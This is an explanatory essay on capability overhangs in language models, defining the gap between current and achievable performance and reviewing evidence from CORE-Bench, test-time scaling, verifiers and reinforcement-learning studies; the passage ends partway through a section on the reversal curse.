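# Capability overhangs in AI systems: unused inference, unused data and unused action as sources of self-improvement

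## What a capability overhang is

A capability overhang is the gap between the best an AI system could do with the model it already has and what it does now. Better instructions, more time to work, the right documents or a new tool can close part of the gap without anyone training a new model. Researchers disagree about how large the gap is and how much a system that closed it on its own would improve.

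Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, showed such a gap in late 2025 on a test called CORE-Bench Hard. In this test, an AI agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper, installs whatever the code needs, runs it and answers questions about the results. A Princeton group that keeps a public leaderboard of agents ran the model in its own standard software, CORE-Agent, where it got 42% of the tasks right. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that the same model got 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding work. Sayash Kapoor (2025) described both runs in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent run $169, according to the group's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

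The group then declared the test solved at 95%. The final increase to that score came from grading changes. After Carlini found grading errors, the group accepted eight answers that the automatic grading had rejected and dropped one task that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The new software did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, scored 51% in CORE-Agent but only 42% in Claude Code. Kapoor offers two possible explanations and commits to neither. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models but hinder stronger ones. If the tuning explains it, part of the 36-point gap came from training the model to work with Claude Code.

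### The basic terms

The model at the centre of such a system is a very large mathematical function. Its *weights* are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. It reads and writes *tokens*, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the function as taking a finite list of tokens and returning a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. Running a trained model to produce output is called *inference*, and the computation this takes is *inference compute*. The model's *context* is the text it can use when producing the next token, and it has a maximum length.

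The *scaffold*, which many sources call the harness, is the prompts, tools, memory and code around the function that turn its outputs into work. CORE-Agent and Claude Code are scaffolds. A *verifier* distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones, and can be a test suite, a proof checker or another model, for example. The automatic marking in CORE-Bench was a faulty verifier.

### A definition

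$P(w, b, i, a)$ is the share of a stated set of tasks that a system gets right, where $w$ is the weights, $b$ is the inference budget (how much computation the system spends, and on what pattern of attempts), $i$ is the information in the context, and $a$ is the actions open to the system, such as running code or searching the web. The scaffold determines $b$, $i$ and $a$. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, makes much the same distinction between the capabilities that training puts into the parameters and observed performance, which depends on how people query the model.

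Let $(b_0, i_0, a_0)$ be the set-up now in use, and let $B$ be the collection of all set-ups that cost no more than a stated budget. Then

$$\text{overhang}(B) = \max_{(b,i,a)\in B} P(w,b,i,a) - P(w,b_0,i_0,a_0).$$

The weights are the same in both terms. The maximum covers every set-up within the budget, including those that leave some of it unspent, because extra computation can make results worse. *Beyond the Black Box* warns that past some point, more reasoning brings accumulated errors or "overthinking". The result here is in percentage points, but some researchers prefer a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement.

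The size of a capability overhang depends on the budget. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With unlimited attempts and a perfect verifier, UNIFORM would eventually solve any problem whose answer can be written down. But if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the only correct answer is ten tokens long, about one attempt in $10^{50}$ would succeed. So nearly everything has an enormous overhang on an unlimited budget, while UNIFORM has practically none on any realistic budget. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), a formal treatment of related ideas, similarly distinguishes a temporary shortage of resources from limits that no increase in resources would remove.

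Budgets matter at ordinary scales too. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. The choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but it changed a given model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, and most of those differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The overhang there would be small for someone with tokens to spare but could be large for someone with a tight token limit. The result also suggests that the 36 points on CORE-Bench may not be typical.

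The measured overhang also depends on the skill of whoever looks for a better set-up. Nobody can compute the maximum in the formula, because there are too many set-ups to try. Instead, people compare the current set-up with the best one anybody has found, which gives a lower bound on the gap, provided they have not simply fitted that set-up to the test questions. For example, the Princeton group missed what Carlini found, even though evaluating agents is its main work.

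The searcher may also be another model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong "builder" model writes a scaffold for a weaker "target" model, whose weights do not change, and the result is scored on a hidden test set. The builder may supply prompts, worked examples, checking passes, or even deterministic solvers, which are ordinary programs that compute the answer directly. The result is then partly due to the builder. A weak model may achieve much more with this help than it could alone, so the relevant measure for self-improvement is what it can achieve without the builder.

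An example with invented numbers may help. A model has to answer 100 questions about a company's accounts, and these are the only set-ups that exist:

| Set-up (all numbers invented) | Cost per question | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Now: one short attempt, no ledger, no code | $0.02 | 40 |
| Five longer attempts, with a check that totals agree | $0.10 | 50 |
| Ledger placed in the context | $0.05 | 58 |
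| Permission to write and run code | $0.04 | 45 |
| All three changes together | $0.40 | 80 |

At 5 cents a question, the overhang is 18 points, because the ledger is the best improvement available at that price. At 50 cents, it is 40 points, but an engineer with 50 cents to spend who didn't know about the ledger would find only 10. The three improvements add up to 33 points separately but give 40 together, because code helps more when the model has a ledger to run it on. The model can't answer the remaining 20 questions with any set-up in the table, and would need different weights to do so.

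### Three gaps

Each single change in the table closes a different kind of gap. The *inference gap* is the set of conclusions that the model could work out from what it already has but doesn't, because it lacks computation or nobody asks. The *data gap* is information within reach, like the ledger, that never enters the context. The *action gap* is the set of things the system could do but never tries. Each gap can be measured by changing one of $b$, $i$ or $a$ and holding the other two fixed.

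Unused inference, unused data and unused action overlap. A web search, for example, is an action taken to get information, and reading the results takes inference. It is sensible to classify a case by what was missing before, but this is not always possible. A change from CORE-Agent to Claude Code may alter all three at once, and Kapoor's comparison cannot separate their effects.

Holding the weights fixed excludes *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller set of examples. It also excludes continual learning that alters the weights during use. In *Position*, a paper on AI governance, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) say that current language models are largely static because such learning often makes a model worse at its old tasks as it learns new ones. A system with fixed weights can still keep notes for its next session, a better prompt, a tool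 it wrote or a corrected version of its own scaffold. Because these persist, the system can improve permanently while its model stays the same.

Harding and Sharadin also count a fine-tuned model as a new model, because tuning differs from training only in degree. But they add that if a very small amount of tuning is enough to make a model succeed at a task, that is indirect evidence that the original could already do it. Fine-tuning can therefore help an evaluator detect an overhang, even though it does not count as closing one.

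### What "able to" means

The definition refers to what a system could do, which needs explaining when the system does not do it. Harding and Sharadin start from the distinction between competence and performance. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that ability in a badly lit room, even if they can't use it there. For a language model, prompts, sampling methods and scaffolds are background conditions, like the lighting, and the model is the function alone. Harding and Sharadin attribute to most practitioners the view that a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions under which it does the task reliably. This is close to the maximum in the formula, without the budget.

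They think this view counts too many things as abilities. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. They therefore add a condition that a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds in those cases where being directed at the task best explains its output. Put crudely, it would succeed if it "tried", in quotation marks because the account doesn't require the model to have a will. A simple behavioural test is whether the output changes when 23 is replaced with 24, but stays the same when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". An evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and measures how often the rest are right.

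On this account, a model can do badly on a task because it doesn't attempt it or because it attempts it and fails, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two. Worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas a request for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success once it does. Developers train models on human preferences partly to make them refuse harmful requests. This training reduces attempts, but Harding and Sharadin argue that it leaves most of the underlying abilities intact. Similarly, if a content filter blocked every harmful output, the filtered product would lack an ability that the model inside it still had.

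They concede a hard case, in which preference training is so thorough that no prompt ever again produces an attempt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. They therefore also require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, and for a model that writes text they measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as success. Availability then depends on the sampling budget, because an output too improbable to sample within any realistic budget is not available in any useful sense.

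Some of what a scaffold achieves may not have been in the model beforehand. Harding and Sharadin themselves say that a sufficiently complex scaffold is better treated as making a new model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives this some mathematical support. Its experiments trained "student" models to imitate scaffolded systems without the scaffold. Students of the same size as the original model performed worse than their teachers, although larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The proposed explanation is that a model that reasons only briefly before answering can compute only what a class of shallow circuits known as $TC^0$ can compute. A scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that probably lie outside that class, such as whether a route exists through a network of one-way links.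 The result assumes that they do, which nobody has proved. The overhang is therefore best understood as a property of the model's weights and surroundings together.

### Where the word comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed two sources of sudden improvement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that readers came to know as overhangs. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his basic equation: the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power, the effort applied to improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it by effort. Recalcitrance might be very low in two places. A human-level machine could quickly read what civilisation has already written, and its owners could simply buy more hardware. Participants in the group called these content and hardware overhangs, and objected to both. Why would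 a machine that reads so fast not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level? Language models have largely gone as the objection predicts, since developers train them on web text from the start. (Hardware overhang also figures in an argument about pausing AI development, which is a separate matter.)

In March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used "overhang" to mean the undiscovered capabilities of a finished model, whereas Bostrom had used it to mean resources that a machine had not yet consumed. Clark wrote that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it, because neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying the model knew the full extent of what it could do or how it could be misused. He said people would discover both over the coming years.

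In January 2026 OpenAI applied the term to its customers. In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) it means the gap between what AI tools can do and what ordinary users do with them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026), a shorter post from the same month, instead compares what the tools can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. The evidence is a count of reasoning tokens, the tokens a model generates while working on a question before it answers. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

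OpenAI admits that this is an imperfect proxy that does not measure the most the tools can do, and argues that it understates the gap because it excludes subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that OpenAI would profit from heavier use, and that token counts do not show that anyone is becoming more productive. OpenAI also reports that 19% of active business users had never tried data analysis, but heise online notes that some of them may have no data to analyse.

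The criticism seems right about the sevenfold figure, which compares how much computation different people use on different questions and does not measure $P$. Heavy users may have harder problems. OpenAI's gap can also close while the technical one stays open. If every subscriber worked like an OpenAI employee, Claude Opus 4.5 would still have scored 42% in CORE-Agent.

### The nearest published taxonomy

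Goemans and colleagues classify "non-model gains", which are capability improvements that do not come from a better base model. *Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model is run. *Systems gain* comes from additions made after standard training, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. *Asset gain* comes from combining a model with assets that its developers and testers did not have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware.

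Inference gain matches the inference gap well. Systems gain covers most of the action gap, but it also includes work on what goes into the context, which belongs to the data gap, and fine-tuning for a narrow use, which changes the weights and so falls outside the overhang. Asset gain resembles the data gap but is much narrower. The ledger in the invented example would not qualify, because a company's access to its own accounts is not restricted. Specialised hardware may expand what a system can do more than the information it has. Goemans and colleagues separately discuss continual learning, gains from putting models into robots and gains from the spread of AI through society. They also warn that real advances tend to mix the types. For example, a hacking agent may need a good scaffold to recognise a software flaw and a lot of inference to test many ways of exploiting it.

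The differences follow from their purpose, which is to find out what a developer might miss when it tests a model before release. They therefore care whether an outsider has something the developer lacks, but care little whether the outsider's improvement changes the weights. They treat the budget much as the definition above does. Because a model's maximum capability is increasingly hard to find, they suggest that developers instead ask what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

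## Thinking longer about a given question

The simplest way to close part of the inference gap is to let a model use more computation on a question that someone has already asked. (Conclusions that nobody asks for are a harder case.) The extra computation can go into one long line of reasoning, many separate attempts, or both.

### Serial and parallel computation

A language model does about the same amount of work for every token, whether the token finishes a nursery rhyme or answers an olympiad problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate the number of arithmetic operations per token as

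$$2\,(N + 2Ldn),$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the width of a layer and $n$ the number of tokens in the context. For a model with 8 billion weights, the first term comes to 16 billion operations. The second term grows with the context, but nothing in the formula depends on how hard the question is. The operations also run through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation that needs more steps in sequence than the layers provide cannot finish within one token.

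Written reasoning gets around this limit because each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model multiplying 347 by 68 can first write down the partial products, 20,820 and 2,776, and then only has to add them. Five hundred tokens of reasoning give the model five hundred passes through its layers, and this computation is *serial* because each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote.

*Parallel* computation means running the model several times on the same question. The attempts differ because the surrounding software picks tokens partly at random, so one may succeed where the others fail, but they cannot build on each other. Search methods combine serial and parallel work by extending several partial solutions at once, scoring them and dropping the weak ones.

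The better approach depends on whether the user needs to save tokens or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared the two using a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths problems. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but a vote among parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

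### Coverage

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.02$, a single attempt nearly always fails, but a hundred attempts include a correct answer about 87% of the time, since $0.98^{100}$ is about 0.13. *Coverage* is the average of pass@k over a set of problems, which is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right.

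Nobody knows $p$ in advance. Brown and colleagues generated $n$ attempts at each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones and calculated

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ include a correct one. Putting $c/n$ straight into the simpler formula would give too low a figure on average, because pass@k rises more and more slowly as $p$ grows.

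For a single problem with success rate $p$, pass@k climbs quickly towards 100% once $k$ passes $1/p$. Pass@k for a whole test rises much more slowly because the problems vary widely in difficulty. With $k$ attempts, a model solves roughly those problems whose $p$ is above $1/k$. If equal numbers of problems have success rates between 1% and 10%, between 0.1% and 1%, and so on down the scale, then each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems, so the number solved grows logarithmically with $k$.

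Brown and colleagues found curves of roughly this shape on most of their tasks, over as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming-contest problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best system of the time with one attempt. But more attempts help only if $p$ is large enough to begin with. The Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the contest problems even in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too little code.

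### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a right answer is somewhere in the pile. A user who can't tell which answer it is gains nothing from it. Suppose that a verifier accepts every right answer and also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Then the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $f = 0.02$, this is about 50%. In 10,000 attempts, the verifier would accept all 200 right answers along with 196 wrong ones. Even though the verifier catches 98% of errors, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

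| Chance that one attempt is right | Coverage with 100 attempts | Share of accepted answers that are right, if the verifier accepts 2% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 100% | 93% |
| 2% | 87% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% |

The last column does not depend on the number of attempts, so someone who submits the first accepted answer will be right at most 51% of the time on the middle problem, however long the model runs. A second check whose mistakes are independent of the first would cut $f$ to 0.04% and raise that 51% to 98%. But running the same tests twice, or asking the same model twice, tends to repeat the same mistakes.

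Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters when no automatic check is available. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They then picked one final answer per problem by majority vote, by the score of a *reward model* (a model trained to rate answers) or by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer that appears in 2% of attempts wins a majority vote only if every wrong answer appears less often.

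Lucky guesses do not explain much of that gap, at least on easier problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 pieces of reasoning that had led to correct answers on a school-level maths test and judged over 90% of them to be sound. A better verifier would therefore have had sound reasoning to detect.

Automatic checks are imperfect too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another. For 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. Such errors can exaggerate a model's ability, but they can also hide it, as grading errors on CORE-Bench did for Claude Opus 4.5.

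A model can also check its own work. Researchers call the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them the *generation-verification gap*. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain et al., 2025) describes language models as more reliable at judging answers than at producing them, but one of its comparisons suggests that the advantage can be small. On AIME-25, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 43.9% right in single attempts. When it generated 160 answers and judged them itself, it got 48.2%. Choosing the most common of 160 answers instead gave 68.3%.

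Self-correction, in which a model rereads an answer and revises it, has a similarly mixed record. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that prompting the models of the time to revise their reasoning did not work well, so they trained a model to do it. That finding is now partly out of date. In tests by Venkatraman and colleagues, ten rounds of revision raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on AIME-25 from 43.9% to 53.3%. Its score on a programming test, where it could not run its code, rose only from 49.6% to 51.4%. Outside feedback still seems to make a large difference. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the institute found that extra computation helped most where agents could check their work by running code or testing an attack, and barely helped where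 feedback was missing or late.

### Inference in place of a larger model

Snell and colleagues asked whether a small model with more time could replace a large one. They sorted maths questions into five levels of difficulty by how often PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, answered them correctly. Revising one answer several times worked well on easier questions, since the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder questions needed separate attempts or a search over different approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty took about a quarter of the computation to match best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a verifier picks from $N$ separate answers.

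They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and inference. The small model did better on easy and intermediate questions, and on some hard ones when it had enough inference compute. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model did better.

The amount of use matters because a larger model costs more to train and also more to run each time. Suppose that the large model is $M$ times the size, that both models train on $X$ tokens, and that the large one then writes $Y$ tokens for its users. On the usual estimate that a token costs three times as much in training as in use, the small model can write

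$$M + 3(M-1)\frac{X}{Y}$$

times as many tokens for the same total cost. With $M = 14$, the multiple is 404 if training used ten times as many tokens as users will ever request, but only about 18 if users request ten times as many as training used. A popular model therefore has much less spare computation per question.

Some of this gain came from new training and so falls outside the overhang, because Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to revise answers and trained a separate model to check individual steps. They also estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 attempts and did not count the compute used for those attempts.

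Several attempts with a small model can also cost less than one attempt with a stronger model. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct five attempts at each SWE-bench Lite problem, and it solved 29.6% of them for $10.80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one attempt at each, solved 26.7% for $51. The comparison relies on tests to pick the working fix, and a programmer facing a new bug may not have those tests. More recently, Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

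### Better ways to spend the same computation

Generating independent answers and choosing one wastes most of the computation on answers that are discarded. Newer methods try to get better answers from the same model without an outside verifier.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the probabilities that the model already assigns to its own text. They raise the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. Sampling at low *temperature*, a common practice that favours likelier tokens, does something similar one token at a time, without accounting for the tokens that could follow. In their example, a two-token answer starts with *a* 40% of the time and *b* 50% of the time. Only one token can follow *a*, while two equally likely tokens can follow *b*, giving two answers with a probability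 of 25% each. Low temperature favours *b*, although the most probable answer, at 40%, starts with *a*.

Nobody can compute the new probabilities directly, because that would mean summing over every possible text. Karan and Du's program writes a block of 192 tokens. Then, ten times before adding the next block, it picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. Karan and Du compared the results with a version of the model trained on maths problems by *reinforcement learning* (RL), which rewards correct answers and adjusts the model's weights to make them more likely.

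| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RL on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The method came close to RL on maths without changing the model's weights, using 8.84 times the usual number of tokens. But lowering the sampling temperature alone gave most of the improvement over ordinary sampling, with no extra computation. The largest reported advantage over RL, 59.8 points on the programming test with a model called Phi-3.5-mini, was measured against an unusually poor result, because RL training had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

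Venkatraman and colleagues' method, recursive self-aggregation, has the model combine its attempts. The model first writes 16 independent solutions. It then receives four of them at random and writes an improved one, and does this 16 times to produce a new set. After ten rounds, the program picks a final solution at random. Combining solutions can help because a wrong solution may contain a correct step that another one lacks, and neither a vote nor a verifier can use that step.

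With recombination, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 73.2% on AIME-25, compared with 68.3% for voting with about the same number of generated solutions. Voting did slightly better on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, where there is less reasoning to recombine. With Gemini 3 Flash, recombination raised the score on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract rule-finding, from 37.78% to 59.31%. Over successive rounds, the score approached a ceiling set by the share of problems for which at least one of the current solutions was right. Recombination therefore seems mainly to recover correct answers that the model already produces some of the time.

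### Returns and costs at large budgets

These experiments mostly used small models and short problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested seven frontier models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on much longer tasks, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the test. Newer models also did better on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

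AISI saw no plateau in these runs, and later found that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. Across a wider set of tests, about 8% of tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, so they would have looked impossible with a smaller budget. In the same work, performance on software engineering tests improved by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

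Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount. If each doubling adds five points, for example, a gain of 25 points would take five doublings, or 32 times the budget. AISI cautions that its samples are too small to measure success rates precisely and that larger samples could shift the curves and plateaus.

Longer tasks also need disproportionately more tokens. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. From a minute to an hour, the human time grows by a factor of 60 and the token count by roughly 1,000. These are only orders of magnitude, but they suggest that cost will limit long tasks before the model runs out of things to try.

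In a December 2024 essay, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor predicted that gains from inference would be large in the short term but unpredictable, and uneven across fields. Their prediction of unevenness has held up well, since the gains depend so much on feedback. The gains look more predictable than they expected, at least within AISI's cyber tests, although the curve changes with each new model. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so the inference gap can widen as models improve if users keep the same limits.

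In mathematics, the verifier can be close to perfect. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 of the unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems one attempt at each problem, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the five, solved two of the problems, or 3%.

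The low score partly reflects how Bloom chose the problems. He picked them for interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026, after AI systems had already solved some of the others. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. That count includes solutions by people as well as by AI systems, so it can't show how many more problems AI systems would have solved with a larger budget. It does show that people or AI systems could solve some of the problems that one $300 attempt missed.

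### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Earlier models gained little from longer reasoning, and Goemans and colleagues credit reinforcement learning (RL) with making inference scaling more effective. The usual form is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. RL changes the weights, so its gains do not count as closing an overhang. But if RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give, the gains measure the overhang that existed before training. Researchers disagree about whether RL does only this.

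Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL, mostly on maths but also on programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models, or *base models*, overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

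The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. They also assigned high probability to the trained models' reasoning, though this check used only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL concentrates a model on solutions it already has, at the expense of rarer ones. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from text written by a stronger model, did raise coverage at every number of attempts.

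By this measure, RL leaves much of the existing ability unused. For all six training algorithms tested, the trained models with one attempt still scored more than 40 points below the base model with 256 attempts. Karan and Du's results also suggest this, since their sampling method achieved most of the benefit of RL on maths using the base model alone.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review that calls the dispute unresolved, also gives a theoretical argument. If a model never produces a correct answer, it never receives a reward, so this kind of training has nothing to reinforce. The argument is sound but limited, because a language model gives almost every text some probability, however small. "Never" therefore means "not within the attempts that training can make", and training runs can make a great many.

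The best counterexamples use tasks on which the base model appears to fail completely. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, an earlier method that used prolonged training, as having extended a model's abilities on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. In its own experiment, on a family of artificial programming puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts but solved all of them after several stages of RL. The base model could have reached these solutions only very rarely, if at all. Assuming the 100 test puzzles received 128 attempts each, the 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000.

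*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build such abilities out of smaller tasks that the model can already do. For example, if a problem needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training makes each step 90% reliable, the model will solve it about 35% of the time. The model could already do every step before training, but in practice it could not solve the whole problem.

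Other results suggest that the effect of RL depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL mainly refined existing abilities when the model had already seen worked solutions to the same questions. When RL started directly from an earlier checkpoint, the success rate rose both with one attempt per question and with 32. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models to solve artificial arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or either way. RL taught the model trained on both methods which one to use for each problem, but a model that had seen only one method did not discover the other.

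The newest studies of small models mostly favour the view that RL makes existing ability easier to reach. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after RL, and found that the base model could solve every one within 64 attempts, though longer training did bring a modest real improvement in reasoning. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-weight model through training and saw coverage with 256 attempts rise from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues had reported a fall. They still conclude that RL adds nothing new, because coverage was so high at the start. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a fall from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts and treats it as decisive, but those percentages would fit a test of 30 problems on which the trained model solved one fewer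 than the base model.

Part of the disagreement comes from reading too much into pass@k, since a high score at large $k$ can include lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution by the base model for 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six AIME problems. Their programming results are harder to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

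A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will fail 128 times in a row about one time in 13. When a trained model's coverage drops below the base model's, it may still be able to produce the missing solutions, only more rarely. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's output to match the base model's, but this recovered only a little of the lost coverage.

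The loss can matter in practice. Venkatraman and colleagues found that ordinary RL made a model worse at recursive self-aggregation on four of five tests. They attribute this to a mismatch between the training, which rewarded the model for answering alone, and the method, which requires it to combine answers. Training the model to combine answers as well removed the problem and usually improved on the original model.

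An overhang is relative to a budget, so an answer that a base model finds once in 4,000 attempts is part of the overhang only for users who can run thousands of attempts and identify the correct one. Most of the RL evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, so it is a weak guide to frontier models, whose base versions few outsiders can test.

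## Conclusions nobody has asked the model to draw

A question determines which learned facts a model uses. Without one, the model may never derive what those facts imply together, however much computation is available.

Philosophers call an agent *logically omniscient* if it knows everything that follows from what it knows. Writing $Kp$ for "the agent knows that $p$", the condition is

$$\text{if } Kp_1,\dots,Kp_n \text{ and } p_1,\dots,p_n \text{ together imply } q, \text{ then } Kq.$$

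Anyone who knew every logical consequence of what they know would know whether White can force a win at chess as soon as they had learned the rules. No person or model knows them all, because there are infinitely many and finding them takes computation. Most are also useless. For example, "Paris is in France" implies "Paris is in France or Spain". Only the useful consequences count towards the overhang.

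### Facts stored in one direction

A model can fail to draw even very simple conclusions from its training data. Training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it, so a sentence that begins with a name and ends with a description trains the model to predict the description from the name, but not the reverse.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model can reverse a fact it was trained on. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, each in 30 different wordings. When the statements put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), the largest model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the statements put the name first, it supplied the description from the name 50% of the time and the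 name from the description 0% of the time. In that last case, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so even a very large number of samples would not have helped. Larger models and more data didn't help either.

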